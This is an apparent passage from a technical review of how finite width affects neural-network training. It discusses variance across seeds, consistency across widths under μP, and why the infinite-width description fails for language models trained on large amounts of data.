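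Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2023 theory gives this variance for deep networks at any strength of feature learning. When feature learning is strong, the variance of the kernels can build up considerably from layer to layer. Random initial weights also slow down learning on fresh examples. In their experiments with convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, finite width noticeably affected both the variance and the average output.

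Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) measured how much trained networks varied between initialisations in *Disentangling Feature and Lazy Training in Deep Neural Networks*. On MNIST, two similar datasets and CIFAR-10, the standard deviation fell approximately as N^(−1/2) with width N, both when the features moved and when they stayed nearly fixed. The result for nearly fixed features is consistent with the Gaussian limit at γ = 1/2 because they subtracted each network's initial output. Averaging several networks improved performance about as much as widening one.

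*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compared individual predictions across widths under μP. On CIFAR-5m, a synthetic extension of CIFAR-10 with millions of images, the predictions of networks of realistic width agreed throughout training. On ImageNet and in language modelling, they agreed early on and then diverged. The variance between initialisations again fell as 1/N, but an ensemble of narrow networks performed worse than a single wide one. Averaging removes only the random deviation, so the narrow networks must also share a systematic error.

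More recent width studies often report agreement in the loss, which is easier to achieve than agreement in the function. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of examples can agree on the right answer for only 80%. In the experiments on hybrid networks, the final training loss at the best learning rate varied by at most 1.7% across three seeds on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This shows that training is reproducible, but two widths and three seeds are too few to determine a power of N.

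The infinite-width description of weight matrices held for CIFAR-10 networks but failed for Lauditi and colleagues' language models. Those models were 192 to 1,536 units wide and were trained on 4 billion tokens, so even the widest processed about 2.6 million tokens per unit of width.

### Why agreement breaks down

A finite network stops behaving like the infinite one when there are many examples per neuron. Each example in a batch adds at most one direction to a weight matrix's update, so the updates occupy few of the N available directions when the total number of examples is much smaller than the width N, but can fill the whole space once it exceeds N. The infinite-width limit predicts that a network will fit any finite dataset perfectly, whereas a narrow network cannot fit all of a large one. Lauditi and colleagues note that the limit therefore overestimates performance when data are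 abundant. Having many outputs has a similar effect, because each output adds its own directions. One of their language models had about 50,000 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, and a width of 768.

Close agreement early in training can also fail later, when networks learn the patterns with small kernel eigenvalues. With 10,000 neurons, random variation changes the kernel by about 0.01. Networks then learn a pattern with eigenvalue 1 about 1% faster or slower. For a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01, the same variation can double the learning speed or stop learning altogether. At t = 100, the remaining error in that pattern could be anywhere from 14% to 100% of its initial value, depending on the seed.

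Under standard initialisation with gradient descent and a learning rate of order 1/√N, the outputs grow as √N, so they cannot converge even in a short run. Making such a network 16 times wider multiplies the scale of its outputs by about 4. The wider network may still predict the same classes as the narrower one, but its probabilities are more extreme.

Learning rates can transfer across widths even when the networks learn different functions. In deep linear networks, Lauditi and colleagues find that the largest stable learning rate depends on the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. Under μP, this eigenvalue is nearly the same at all widths, even when width, input dimension and number of examples are comparable in size and the losses differ noticeably between widths.
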